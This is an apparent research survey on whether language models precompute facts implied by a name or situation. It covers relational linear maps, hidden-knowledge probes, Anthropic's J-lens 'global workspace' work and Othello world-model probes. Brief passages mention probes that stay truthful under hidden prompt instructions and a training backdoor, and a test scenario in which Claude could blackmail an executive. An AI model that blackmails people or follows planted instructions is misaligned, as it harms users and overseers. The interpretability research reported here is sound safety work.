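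Even a perfect map would not prove that the name's vector contains the answer. Suppose the vectors for 24 countries were at right angles to one another and encoded only which country each one represented. A single matrix could still map each vector to the one for its capital, but the pairings of countries and capitals would then be stored in the matrix. *W* might contain such pairings because it summarises what the later layers do. Testing the map on new countries doesn't rule this out, since the model's weights also store the pairings for those countries.

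Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence that a relation's map is not just a lookup table. They applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and found that the maps extract broad properties that several relations share. For example, the maps from a capital city to its country and from a dish to its country both extract a general "country of" property. A table of capitals would not work for dishes, so the vectors for cities and dishes probably encode the country in a common form.

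Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, asked why the maps work for some relations and not others. On OLMo-3-7B, a map for capitals matched the model 87.5% of the time, and a map for people's fathers 7.5%. They built another map using the prompt "… is known for", which names no relation, and recorded how highly this map ranked the answer the model would later give to each question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the success of the relation's own map. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

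Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation tends to have a linear map if the subject's representation readily evokes the answer, which is close to what the forum commenter may have meant by "salient". As a check, they had the model write freely about each subject. The text mentioned a city's country 96% of the time, but a person's father only 11% and a superhero's archenemy 6%. The attributes rate did not predict where the maps would work in any of the seven models. A vector can evoke many words from an entity's Wikipedia article without making a particular fact about it easy to read.

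Some relations, such as the gender of a first name, don't fit this account. Nobody is known for the gender of their name, but a map for it works well because there are only two possible answers. Some failures are mistakes about who the name refers to. For Rolf Thommessen, whom the dataset lists as an actor, the top token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen handles whistleblowing.

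Eight examples may also be too few to find everything that is linearly readable. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used more examples per relation and scored each prediction as 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so second place scores 0.5. At the best layer, the average was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. A map trained on more examples can find fainter signals, but it can also learn to guess one fact from another, such as someone's native language from their nationality.

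### A true attribute behind a false answer

Researchers can apply the map for a relation to any activation and convert the result into a token, a method Hernandez and colleagues call an *attribute lens*. They applied one lens for sports and another for universities to GPT-J's activations for "Bill Bradley was a", which mentions no sport or university. Both lenses gave high scores to attributes of Bradley, a senator who had played basketball and studied at Princeton.

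They also used prompts designed to make the model say something false. One kind of prompt stated twice that the capital city of England is Oslo and then began the sentence again. Another stated it once and told the model to repeat it exactly. GPT-J nearly always answered "Oslo", but the lens for capitals, applied at the last "England", typically had "London" among its top three tokens. The table gives the results for 11,891 prompts of each kind, all about facts that the model got right without the false statement.

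| Prompt | Model's top token is true | Lens's top token is true | True answer in lens's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood stated twice | 2% | 54% | 71% |
| Falsehood with instruction to repeat | 3% | 63% | 78% |

A false statement can therefore control the output while the true attribute remains readable. In the England example, however, the text mentions capitals before the name ("the capital city of"). The Bradley example is better evidence of precomputation, but it is only one case.

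The surrounding text can also change what a model's representation of a name contains. Some questions, such as who leads a country, have different answers in different years. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found in four models that the year shapes the vector at the subject's last token, and later layers then read the answer for that year from it. Information about the year also reaches the end of the prompt directly from the text, and the effects of the two routes add up.

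### Answers that a probe ranks higher than the model does

If activations can carry a truth that the output contradicts, models may know more facts than they state. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a way to measure this. For each question, they collected right and wrong answers, paired every right one with every wrong one, and calculated

*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

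The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a linear probe on its activations. If the probe gives a higher *K* than every output-based score, the model has *hidden knowledge*.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW also makes an engine called the B58. There were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model Gemma 2 was more likely to generate the right answer than the wrong one in three pairs. When it had to judge whether each answer was true, its probabilities ranked the right answer higher in five pairs. The probe ranked the right answer higher in all eight.

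Over about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's *K* was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Two later studies found much smaller gaps. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. The difference between the model's own output scores for yes and no did so 89% of the time. That difference always favoured yes, so moving the cut-off for answering yes raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In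 a model with eight billion weights, the probe's ranking was better than the output's by less than one percentage point. A bad cut-off cannot explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, though, because *K* depends only on the order of the scores.

In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on multiple-choice questions. On each of three knowledge tests, a direction for correct answers did worse than the best output-based method for every model. They estimated the direction from only 50 questions, whereas Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on about 2,000 and asked for harder facts, such as a person's spouse or a singer's record label. So hidden knowledge may be common for obscure facts and rare for the facts that standard tests cover.

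There is also some doubt about what these probes detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, and finds that some false answers produce nearly the same patterns as true ones. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), probes on a model's own activations were better than probes on another model's at predicting whether the model would answer factual questions correctly, but they were no better in mathematics. This difference would be expected if the probes detect the retrieval of particular memories.

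More important for claim B, the probe of Gekhman and colleagues reads the activations after the model has processed both the question and a proposed answer. Like a truth probe, it shows that the model can recognise the answer, but not that the answer was already in the activations when the model had read only "Volvo B58".

A name can fail to bring up a fact that the model has learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts when given the text that preceded each one in the original passage, typically about 100 words. But a fact counted as known only if a model usually answered all four questions about it correctly. Two were direct, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two were reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.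 Without written reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed this test for 25–33% of the facts, and failures were disproportionately common for obscure facts and reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may consist of facts like these, which the right context would bring out. If so, the enrichment of a name is incomplete even for facts that are in the weights.

### Learned facts and implied facts

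Many texts state that Paris is the capital of France, so a model that makes "Paris" readable at "France" is recalling something it learned. The commenter expected salient learned facts like this one to be readable. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) distinguishes two operations that can happen at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan". A feed-forward block can combine the two words into a feature for one person, and it can also recall attributes that neither word contains. A recalled attribute goes beyond the input text, so it refutes the simple reading of claim B. But if the training texts stated that attribute outright, it is not an implication of other things the model learned.

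Spelling allows a cleaner comparison, because it determines both a word's last letter and its length. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, put words into the sentence *The word "cat" appears in this sentence*, which contains no question, and trained probes on the activations at the word. In all 16 models, the probes could read the first and last letters. About 70% of what they could read about letters was already in the token vectors before the first layer. They could not predict the word's length any better than a guess based on the set of letters it contains. When the prompt asked for the length, probes could read it at the end of the prompt. Putting a question before the word changed the activations at the word no more than any other change of opening did. So the models store letters with a word but compute its length only when the prompt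 asks for it.

One-step facts about entities seem to divide similarly. A city's country can usually be read from the representation of its name, as can many capitals and athletes' sports. A person's father or a company's chief executive usually can't, at least with a linear map, and later layers seem to do more of the computation for these facts. A nonlinear decoder might still find them in the name's representation.

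Some attributes that can be read from a name's activations probably never appeared in the training data. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that linear models trained on a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics from activations better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. But a linear model can estimate a region's unemployment from features for its country and main industry, so the linear model may be making the inference rather than the language model.

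In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained a probe on the activations at a name to predict how many questions about that entity the model would answer correctly. No training text could have stated that number, because it depends on what the finished model has learned, so it is a good candidate for an implication that can already be read at the name. They also found that the probe's predictions followed changes in the model's knowledge after further training, which we would not expect if the probe detected only how famous the entity is.

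## Concepts held in mid-layer activations and facts fetched on request

After reading "France", a model could work out the capital, language, currency and other facts in advance, or it could keep the concept of France in its activations and fetch each fact when a question requires it. The second approach needs much less room. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic report evidence for the second approach, mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a new method that reads concepts from a model's middle layers and exchanges one for another. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of how people become conscious of information, but the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

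### Reading words from average effects

Their method, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, finds the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either next or later in the text. Let *x* be the residual-stream vector at some position in a middle layer, and let *y* be the vector after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Like the linear maps for single relations, the lens is an average of Jacobians, which record how *y* responds to small changes in *x*, but it averages over all kinds of text:

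*J* = average of ∂*y*/∂*x*

The average covers 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and gives one matrix *J* for each layer. To read an activation, researchers compute

softmax(*W* · norm(*Jx*))

Here norm rescales the vector, *W* is the matrix the model uses to score every token after its last layer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The reading is the list of highest-ranked tokens.

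Averaging over many texts separates a concept from its effects in one particular text. Strengthening the concept of a spider makes the answer "8" more likely when the question is how many legs the animal that spins webs has. In most other texts, it makes the word "spider" more likely to come up but not "8". Suppose a small step in some direction raises the score of *spider* by 0.2 in all 1,000 passages, and the score of *8* by 3 in only one of them. The average increases are 0.2 and 0.003, so the lens labels the direction *spider*.

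This matters for claim B, because if a lens computed conclusions itself, the model would appear to have computed them already. An older method, the *tuned lens*, has this problem because it is trained to predict the model's final output from earlier activations. On a question with the bridge entity Mars and the answer *red*, it showed *red* from 38% of the way through the network onwards, while the J-lens showed *color*, then *Mars*, then *red*.

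Anthropic published invited comments on the work from outside researchers as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In it, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains why the two lenses differ. A fitted prediction picks up whatever usually goes with a concept, including things the model computes only in later layers. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that later computation. The J-lens therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a Jacobian can still pick up fixed associations.

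The simpler *logit lens* leaves out *J* and applies the model's last step directly to *x*. Geva and colleagues used it to rank words at "Iron Man". Hugging Face compared it with the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

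### About 25 words at a time

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. There are more tokens than entries in the residual stream, so mixtures of these directions can reproduce almost any activation. Without a limit on how many directions can be combined, every activation would contain every word to some degree. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of vectors that are sums of a few of these directions, usually up to 25, with no negative weights. An algorithm looks for the point in the J-space closest to a given activation. The words in that sum are the readable contents, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space.

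They settled on 25 directions because adding further ones typically improved the match no more than adding random ones. These contents never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions achieve. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and become predictions of the next token in the last few, so the experiments concentrate on the layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network.

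The J-space may hold even fewer than 25 separate things. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read appeared in the readings at any one point, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the model had read the first few, including animals it hadn't reached yet. It was apparently representing the category through its members. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, suggest that the J-space holds a small number of coherent ideas, each spread over many words. In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and two co-authors point out that the lens could also undercount, because it misses concepts that have no token of their own. Either way, the number is tiny compared with the 8,000 three-step chains that started at each name in the earlier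 counting example, so the J-space has room for only a small selection of a text's implications.

The researchers edit the contents by swapping the strengths of two concepts. Suppose the direction for France is (1, 0, 0), the direction for China is (0, 1, 0), and the current activation is (3, 0.2, 5). The swap changes it to (0.2, 3, 5). The 5 stands for everything else in the activation, which stays the same. Real directions overlap, so the researchers first calculate how much of each one the activation contains after allowing for the other.

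### The same swap for different questions

In one test, the prompts asked for France's capital, language, continent or currency. The researchers made the same edit for each prompt, swapping *France* for *China* at every position in a band of middle layers. The model answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the edit could not have changed all four answers if each type of question relied on its own copy of the country.

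This is strong evidence for claim A in the case of countries, because the concept has a known direction and changing it has the predicted effects. It also shows how a model can be ready for many questions without storing the answers. If the activations had already carried Paris, French and Europe as independent conclusions, swapping only the country should have left them in place. But the swap covered many layers, so the model might have computed some of the answers early and then replaced them. The test shows that the answers depend on a shared concept, but not exactly when the model computes each one.

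Nanda gives a reason to expect this arrangement. If many parts of a network produce a concept and many others use it, a common direction is useful to all of them, much as a common interface is useful to programmers. But if only one part produces the concept and only one other part uses it, any format that works between those two is enough. The forum reply's argument about kings is similar, and both arguments imply that there is little benefit in a shared direction for rare implications.

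The swap was much less reliable outside geography. Gurnee and colleagues tried it with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions per category and 12 pairs of items per question, for a total of 192 trials. The intended answer ranked first in 76 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At ordinary strength, the swap succeeded in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. When it failed, the model usually still gave the original answer, but the intended one had often moved up the ranking.

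Swaps tended to fail where the original concept was already weak in the readings. For small numbers, this may be because the model calculates with them outside the J-space, or because it has a shared representation of each number that does not line up with the direction for the number word. The second explanation would be compatible with claim A, but the J-lens cannot distinguish between the two.

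### The unspoken middle step

A two-step question is a harder test because the intermediate concept is in neither the text nor the answer. The word "spider" isn't in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", yet *spider* appears in the middle layers. Replacing it with *ant* changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated this with 50 such questions, replacing each intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement ranked first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

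The swap could have worked by accident if the direction for *spider* already included some of *8*. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which the two kinds of swap took effect. If the first kind worked only through a hidden answer, the depths should have been the same, but swapping the bridge entity took effect about 17% earlier. The model therefore seems to represent the spider first and fetch its number of legs afterwards, as we would expect of a fact computed on demand.

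Gurnee and colleagues also built a direction for each bridge entity without using the lens. They averaged the activations from several prompts that implied the entity and subtracted the average for all the entities. About 10–15% of this direction's variance lay in the J-space. Swapping only that part produced the intended answer on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping only the rest produced it on 28%. When they repeated the second swap but held the concept's J-space contents at their original values, the rate fell to 6%. The rest of the direction therefore seems to have worked mainly by changing what entered the J-space in later layers.

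For the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readings in Opus 4.5 reached 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the answer 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, while replacing 21 with 63 favoured 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The effect of inserting 63 depended on which step it replaced, so the later layers must have been calculating with it. Replacing the original 4 or 17 with other numbers had almost no effect, so the first addition evidently took place outside the J-space.

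### A character count without a number

Text with lines of a fixed width gives a model a reason to count characters, because it has to predict where each line will break. Gurnee and colleagues used 11 short passages of this kind to compare three tasks. Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the text, say how many characters a line had, or give the first letter of that number. They then exchanged every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. These are the results for a passage where the answer was 46:

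| Task | Positions where a number appears in the readings | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 0 | Line breaks at about the right place | Unchanged |
| Give the count | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | More than 20 | F | S |

The other passages followed the same pattern, and the model nearly always did all three tasks correctly. It never wrote a number in the third task, so the numbers in the readings cannot just have been preparation for writing them.

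The model must also have had the count in some form during the first task, because it broke the lines in the right places. It may have used a smooth curve like the one Goodfire describes for the position of characters in a line, which need not resemble any number word. The swap did not move the line breaks, but this is little further evidence because the readings contained no number words to exchange. The number words appeared only when the task called for them, although the count influenced the output in all three tasks.

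This makes a blank reading weak evidence for claim B. The model had been using the count all along and only converted it into words on request, but someone relying on the J-lens alone would conclude that it computed the count only when asked. Acharya and colleagues' finding about the lengths of single words is more convincing because they trained probes for the length itself instead of looking for words that name it.

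Grammar gives a similar result. In one passage where the next word had to be an adjective, the model predicted "unacceptable", but *adjective* never appeared in the readings. When the model was instead asked for the next word's part of speech, *adjective* appeared in the readings at three positions in the same passage. In another experiment, a probe that did not use the J-space responded strongly to past-tense sentences, while the word *past* remained far down the lens's ranking.

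### A language name that only some tasks use

The number was missing from the J-space during the line-breaking task. The name of a language is present there, but some tasks don't depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages without saying what language they were in. For a Spanish passage, *Spanish* appeared in the readings about equally often whether the model had to continue the text, check it for a change of language, name the language or answer a question that depended on it.

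The researchers then replaced *Spanish* with *French* in the activations at the question. The model named the language as French. When asked for a famous author and a greeting in the language of the passage, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez and "Bonjour" instead of "Hola". But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. Across all eight passages, the edit changed the answers to the direct and indirect questions almost every time and hardly affected the other two tasks.

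The edit did not change the activations at the passage, so the model could have taken the language from the Spanish words when it continued the text. But it followed the edit when naming the language, even though the same words were available. As Hugging Face puts it, the model seems to have at least two routes for using the same fact. An intervention can therefore show that a feature matters for one task without showing whether it matters for another. If the researchers had tested only the continuation, they would have concluded that the model did not use the direction for *Spanish* at all.

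### Conclusions that come before any question

Some readings contain conclusions that nobody asked for. According to Anthropic, when Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, the J-space contained *ERROR*. In another case, a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a medicine, apparently without realising it was dangerous. *WARNING* and *dangerous* appeared while the model was still reading the message. In an earlier version of the model, trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, these words appeared only once it began to write its reply. Ten similar prompts, including one about sanding old paint without a respirator, showed a similar difference between the two versions.

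These conclusions count as implications, because the message does not say that the dose is dangerous. So claim B cannot mean that models work out every implication only when asked. The comparison between the two versions also suggests that a model works out an implication early when its training makes that useful. An assistant nearly always has to detect a danger to reply well, so its training rewards detecting it as early as possible. Detecting the danger is less useful for a model that only predicts the rest of an unsuspecting user's message. However, a one-word reading doesn't show how much reasoning led to it. The model may have compared the dose with a safe limit, or it may have learned to associate large amounts of medicine with danger.

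Plans can also appear before the model acts on them. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the readings contained *fight* before the model had written any of the next line, which ended in "the coming fight". Replacing *fight* with *light* changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also determined the word before it.

### What a model loses without the J-space

To find out what the J-space is needed for, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would affect its reasoning more than its ability to say a particular word. When they used the widest band, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model still did almost as well at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was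 positive or negative, and finding an answer in a given passage.

Performance fell sharply on several other tasks, including summarizing, translating, making analogies and writing sonnets. The altered Sonnet 4.5 did worse on them than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did with its activations intact. It also did much worse on mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately than when it could write out its working. A chain of thought apparently replaces some use of the J-space, because the model can write down its intermediate results instead of holding them there.

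The researchers call the tasks that survive without the J-space "automatic" and the others "flexible", but the distinction is not clear enough to predict which tasks need the J-space. They suggest treating independence from the J-space as a working definition of "automatic", which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need it. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve the J-space, and the multiple-choice results fit this. But performance fell sharply on open trivia questions, where the model had to produce the answer itself, possibly because retrieving a fact requires more of the J-space than recognising it.

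### Concepts without a token

The lens can return a concept's name only if that name is a single token. When Sonnet 4.5 read a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive, the readings contained *black*, the first part of "blackmail". For one question with the bridge entity photosynthesis, the closest reading was *phot*. A reader may guess the whole word from such a fragment, but swaps that use fragments often fail.

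Gurnee and colleagues therefore tried a second method, called the *template lens*. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word without using it. They averaged the activations at the end of these passages and adjusted the average to emphasize what distinguished that word, which gave them a direction for each word. When they swapped the direction for *Tchaikovsky* with the one for *Beethoven* in the model's activations during a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the answer changed from Russian to German. The template lens worked about equally well for short and long words. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the answer too early, so it is less suitable for finding when a model draws a conclusion.

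Both lenses also produce lists of separate words, which do not show how the model connects them. A reading with *spider*, *legs* and *eight* would fit both "spiders have eight legs" and "eight spiders have legs". An implication is usually a whole proposition, so even a full list of active concepts might not show whether the model had drawn it.

Butlin and colleagues object in the commentaries that the lens selects directions by their effect on later words, so many of them would be expected to be influential even if they have little else in common. They accept that some representations are available for reports and flexible reasoning, but want more evidence that these form a single system with shared rules for what enters it. Claim A requires only that such representations are available. Whether they form a single system matters more for claim B, because shared rules could help predict which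 implications a model works out in advance. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism that puts a concept into the J-space.

### Results on open models

Other researchers can repeat this work on models with public weights. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* supplies lenses for eight of them, including a variant that computes the Jacobian differently. A forum post, *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the method did not work on that much older and smaller model. This doesn't contradict the original findings, which come from large models, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small ones have anything similar. The readings from Gemma 3 4B suggest that a model does not have to be very large, but they did not include any swaps.

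Nanda and two co-workers made the most detailed replication attempt in the commentaries, on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 passages to compute the lens. Swaps had only a weak effect on what the model said it was thinking of. The lens also found the expected concepts in questions that mixed languages and in misspelled texts. Tests with rhymes and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of errors in the experiments or because Qwen is a weaker model than Claude. Qwen's vocabulary also includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as one that means "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the lens output at ambiguous sentences, and suppressing them made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The J-lens could not have labelled this step in a model without such tokens.

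The two-step questions are the most important test for claim B, but the replication was inconclusive on them. Swapping the bridge entity changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda thinks the questions were too easy. If the direction for Paris is roughly the direction for France plus a general direction for capitals, a model can reach "Paris" by adding the two, without first identifying France and then looking up its capital. Swapping *France* would then change the answer even without an intermediate step. Nanda finds this explanation unlikely for Claude because swapping the bridge entity took effect earlier than swapping the answer, but the Qwen results do not rule it out.

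## Whether models keep track of a situation or work it out when asked

In a story about boxes, nearly every sentence can change the situation. If a box holds only an apple and someone takes it out, the box is then empty, even if the text never mentions it again. A model could represent the whole *world state*, meaning the situation at that point, after every sentence, or it could gather the relevant sentences only when asked a question. In the first case, a probe should be able to detect that the box is empty before anyone asks. In the second, claim B would be true of most such facts. Researchers have found evidence for both, though mostly in different kinds of model.

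### A board behind a list of moves

The best evidence that models track a full world state comes from board games. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model only on the written moves of chess games. It predicted legal moves with high accuracy and seemed to be tracking the board, but they did not examine its activations. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues examined the activations of a model trained on Othello, which has simpler rules.

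In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and all the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists only the squares where the players put their discs, so a reader who wants to know who owns a square has to work out every change of colour since the start.

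Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or any indication that there was a board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this accuracy, because a model trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well on games it could not have seen.

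They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra nonlinear layer got only about 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the untrained network. The activations seemed to encode the board, but in a form that a weighted sum could not extract.

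Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed to read the Othello board because they used the wrong labels. The model predicts the moves of both players, so it helps to know which discs belong to whoever moves next. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of the squares correctly at the best layer, while linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" reached at most 75%. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. This has the form of an exclusive-or, which a linear probe can't compute from ownership and turn. About half of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised the empty squares and guessed the colours of the others would score roughly 75%. A probe can therefore fail because researchers chose the wrong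 description of a feature that the model does represent.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses the board represented in its activations. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe's output changed to a different colour for one disc. They then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting both wrong and missing moves. The model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got an equally good result, 0.10 errors, by simply adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream.

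Researchers have found similar boards in other models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that its linear probes worked even on a one-layer model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and concluded that all had learned the layout of the board.

This is strong evidence for claim A, and it also limits claim B. The colour of a disc that has changed colour several times follows from the whole list of moves and is not written in any token. The model still works out dozens of such facts in a single forward pass.

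### Many local rules

A transformer can't easily update the board after each move, as a person following the game would, because information inside it travels only from lower layers to higher ones. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains that if layer 5 completes the board after the tenth move, the model can use that board for the eleventh move only from layer 6 onwards. It can then use the resulting board for the twelfth move only from layer 7, so an eight-layer model would run out of layers after a few moves.

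The Othello model instead recomputes the board from the list of moves at each position. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim project report from 2024, presents evidence that it does this with many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. One rule is that if A4 has been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and later layers then correct the error. The model's estimate for a square often changes back and forth over roughly the first five layers before it settles.

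The model seems to find legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and individual neurons in three of the later layers detect about three quarters of them almost perfectly. The researchers could not rule out that the model also uses a single compact algorithm.

The model can also sometimes find the legal moves without first working out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move onwards, it sometimes got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. This became more common towards the end of the game, when few squares are empty and simpler cues may be enough. Changing the board in the activations still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, so the model apparently uses both the board and simpler cues.

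So even this model does not keep a running record. Unlike a model that answers on demand, it works out nearly the whole board at every move.

The same one-way flow can make a conclusion hard to use after the model has reached it. Mozer and colleagues give the example of Fred, who takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Lepori and colleagues found that in Gemma 2, the activations at "bank" were ambiguous in the early layers and settled on a river bank only in deep ones, so the early layers at later words can't use that result. In a similar conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a river bank and then said that Fred would very probably find a cash machine there. Mozer and colleagues note that newer models rarely make this mistake.

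### Who lives where

Unlike a board with 64 fixed squares, ordinary texts can describe far too many facts about people to train a probe for each one. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) therefore assembled facts from parts in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. They studied Tulu 2, a model with 13 billion weights, using texts that describe two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

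A *propositional probe* works in two stages. First, linear probes for names, countries, occupations and foods look at the activations at every token and return either a value, such as *Laos*, or nothing. The method then has to determine who lives in Laos. Feng and Steinhardt had found earlier that activations in such texts contain a *binding vector* in addition to the meaning of the word:

activation at *Laos* ≈ vector for Laos + binding vector for the first person

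If Alice lives in Laos, the activation at *Alice* contains a binding vector similar to the one at *Laos*. The method pairs each country, occupation or food with the name whose binding vector matches best, and returns statements such as "Alice lives in Laos".

Feng and colleagues fitted the probes only on simple template sentences. On short stories and Spanish translations, the probes came within 10% of the score from asking the model directly. The researchers also tested three situations in which the model tends to answer wrongly: instructions hidden in the prompt, a backdoor added in training, and gender stereotypes. The probes' statements matched the text more often than the model's answers did, just as "London" remained readable in GPT-J when it answered "Oslo".

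This supports claim A, but most of the statements were already in the text, and the researchers' own algorithm matched the countries to the names. The activations contain the parts, with labels that show which belong together. The gender test comes closer to testing for an implied fact. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a text that places a nurse in Singapore and says that the person living in Canada is female. The CEO is the other person in the text, so the CEO must be female. This can be read from the activations only if the model linked "the person living in Canada" to the CEO before any question was asked.

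The same paper finds that binding information keeps the same structure when sentences are shuffled, but that its position in activation space varies from text to text. The "specific place" in claim A may therefore depend partly on the text.

Nothing changes in these descriptions, so they don't test whether a model updates its representation of a situation. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) examined changing situations in the models BART and T5. In one set of texts, an opening sentence lists the contents of several beakers, and later sentences describe changes to them. A linear probe could read a beaker's current contents from the activations at the words that first described it. Those activations can reflect later changes because BART and T5, unlike GPT or Llama, let each word's activations draw on later words when they read a text.

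*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) judged models by their predictions instead of by probes, and concluded that the models either did not capture the world state or did not use it.

### Seven boxes and one question

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for running records in general-purpose models. Their texts describe the contents of seven boxes and then put objects in, take them out or move them. Each text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". One of their prompts goes through the following states:

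| After this step | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

Boxes 3 to 6 contain a television, a brain, a book and a pin throughout. The text doesn't identify which box matters until the last few words.

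Tang and colleagues trained three sets of linear probes on the activations at the final *the*, mainly in CodeLlama, a model with 13 billion weights. Each set had one probe for each of the 100 objects that could appear in a text:

- **Global probes** had to say which box the object was in, or that it was in none. Here the right answers are Box 1 for the peach, the watch and the apple, Box 2 for the clock, and so on. The jar and the 91 objects that the text never mentions are in no box.
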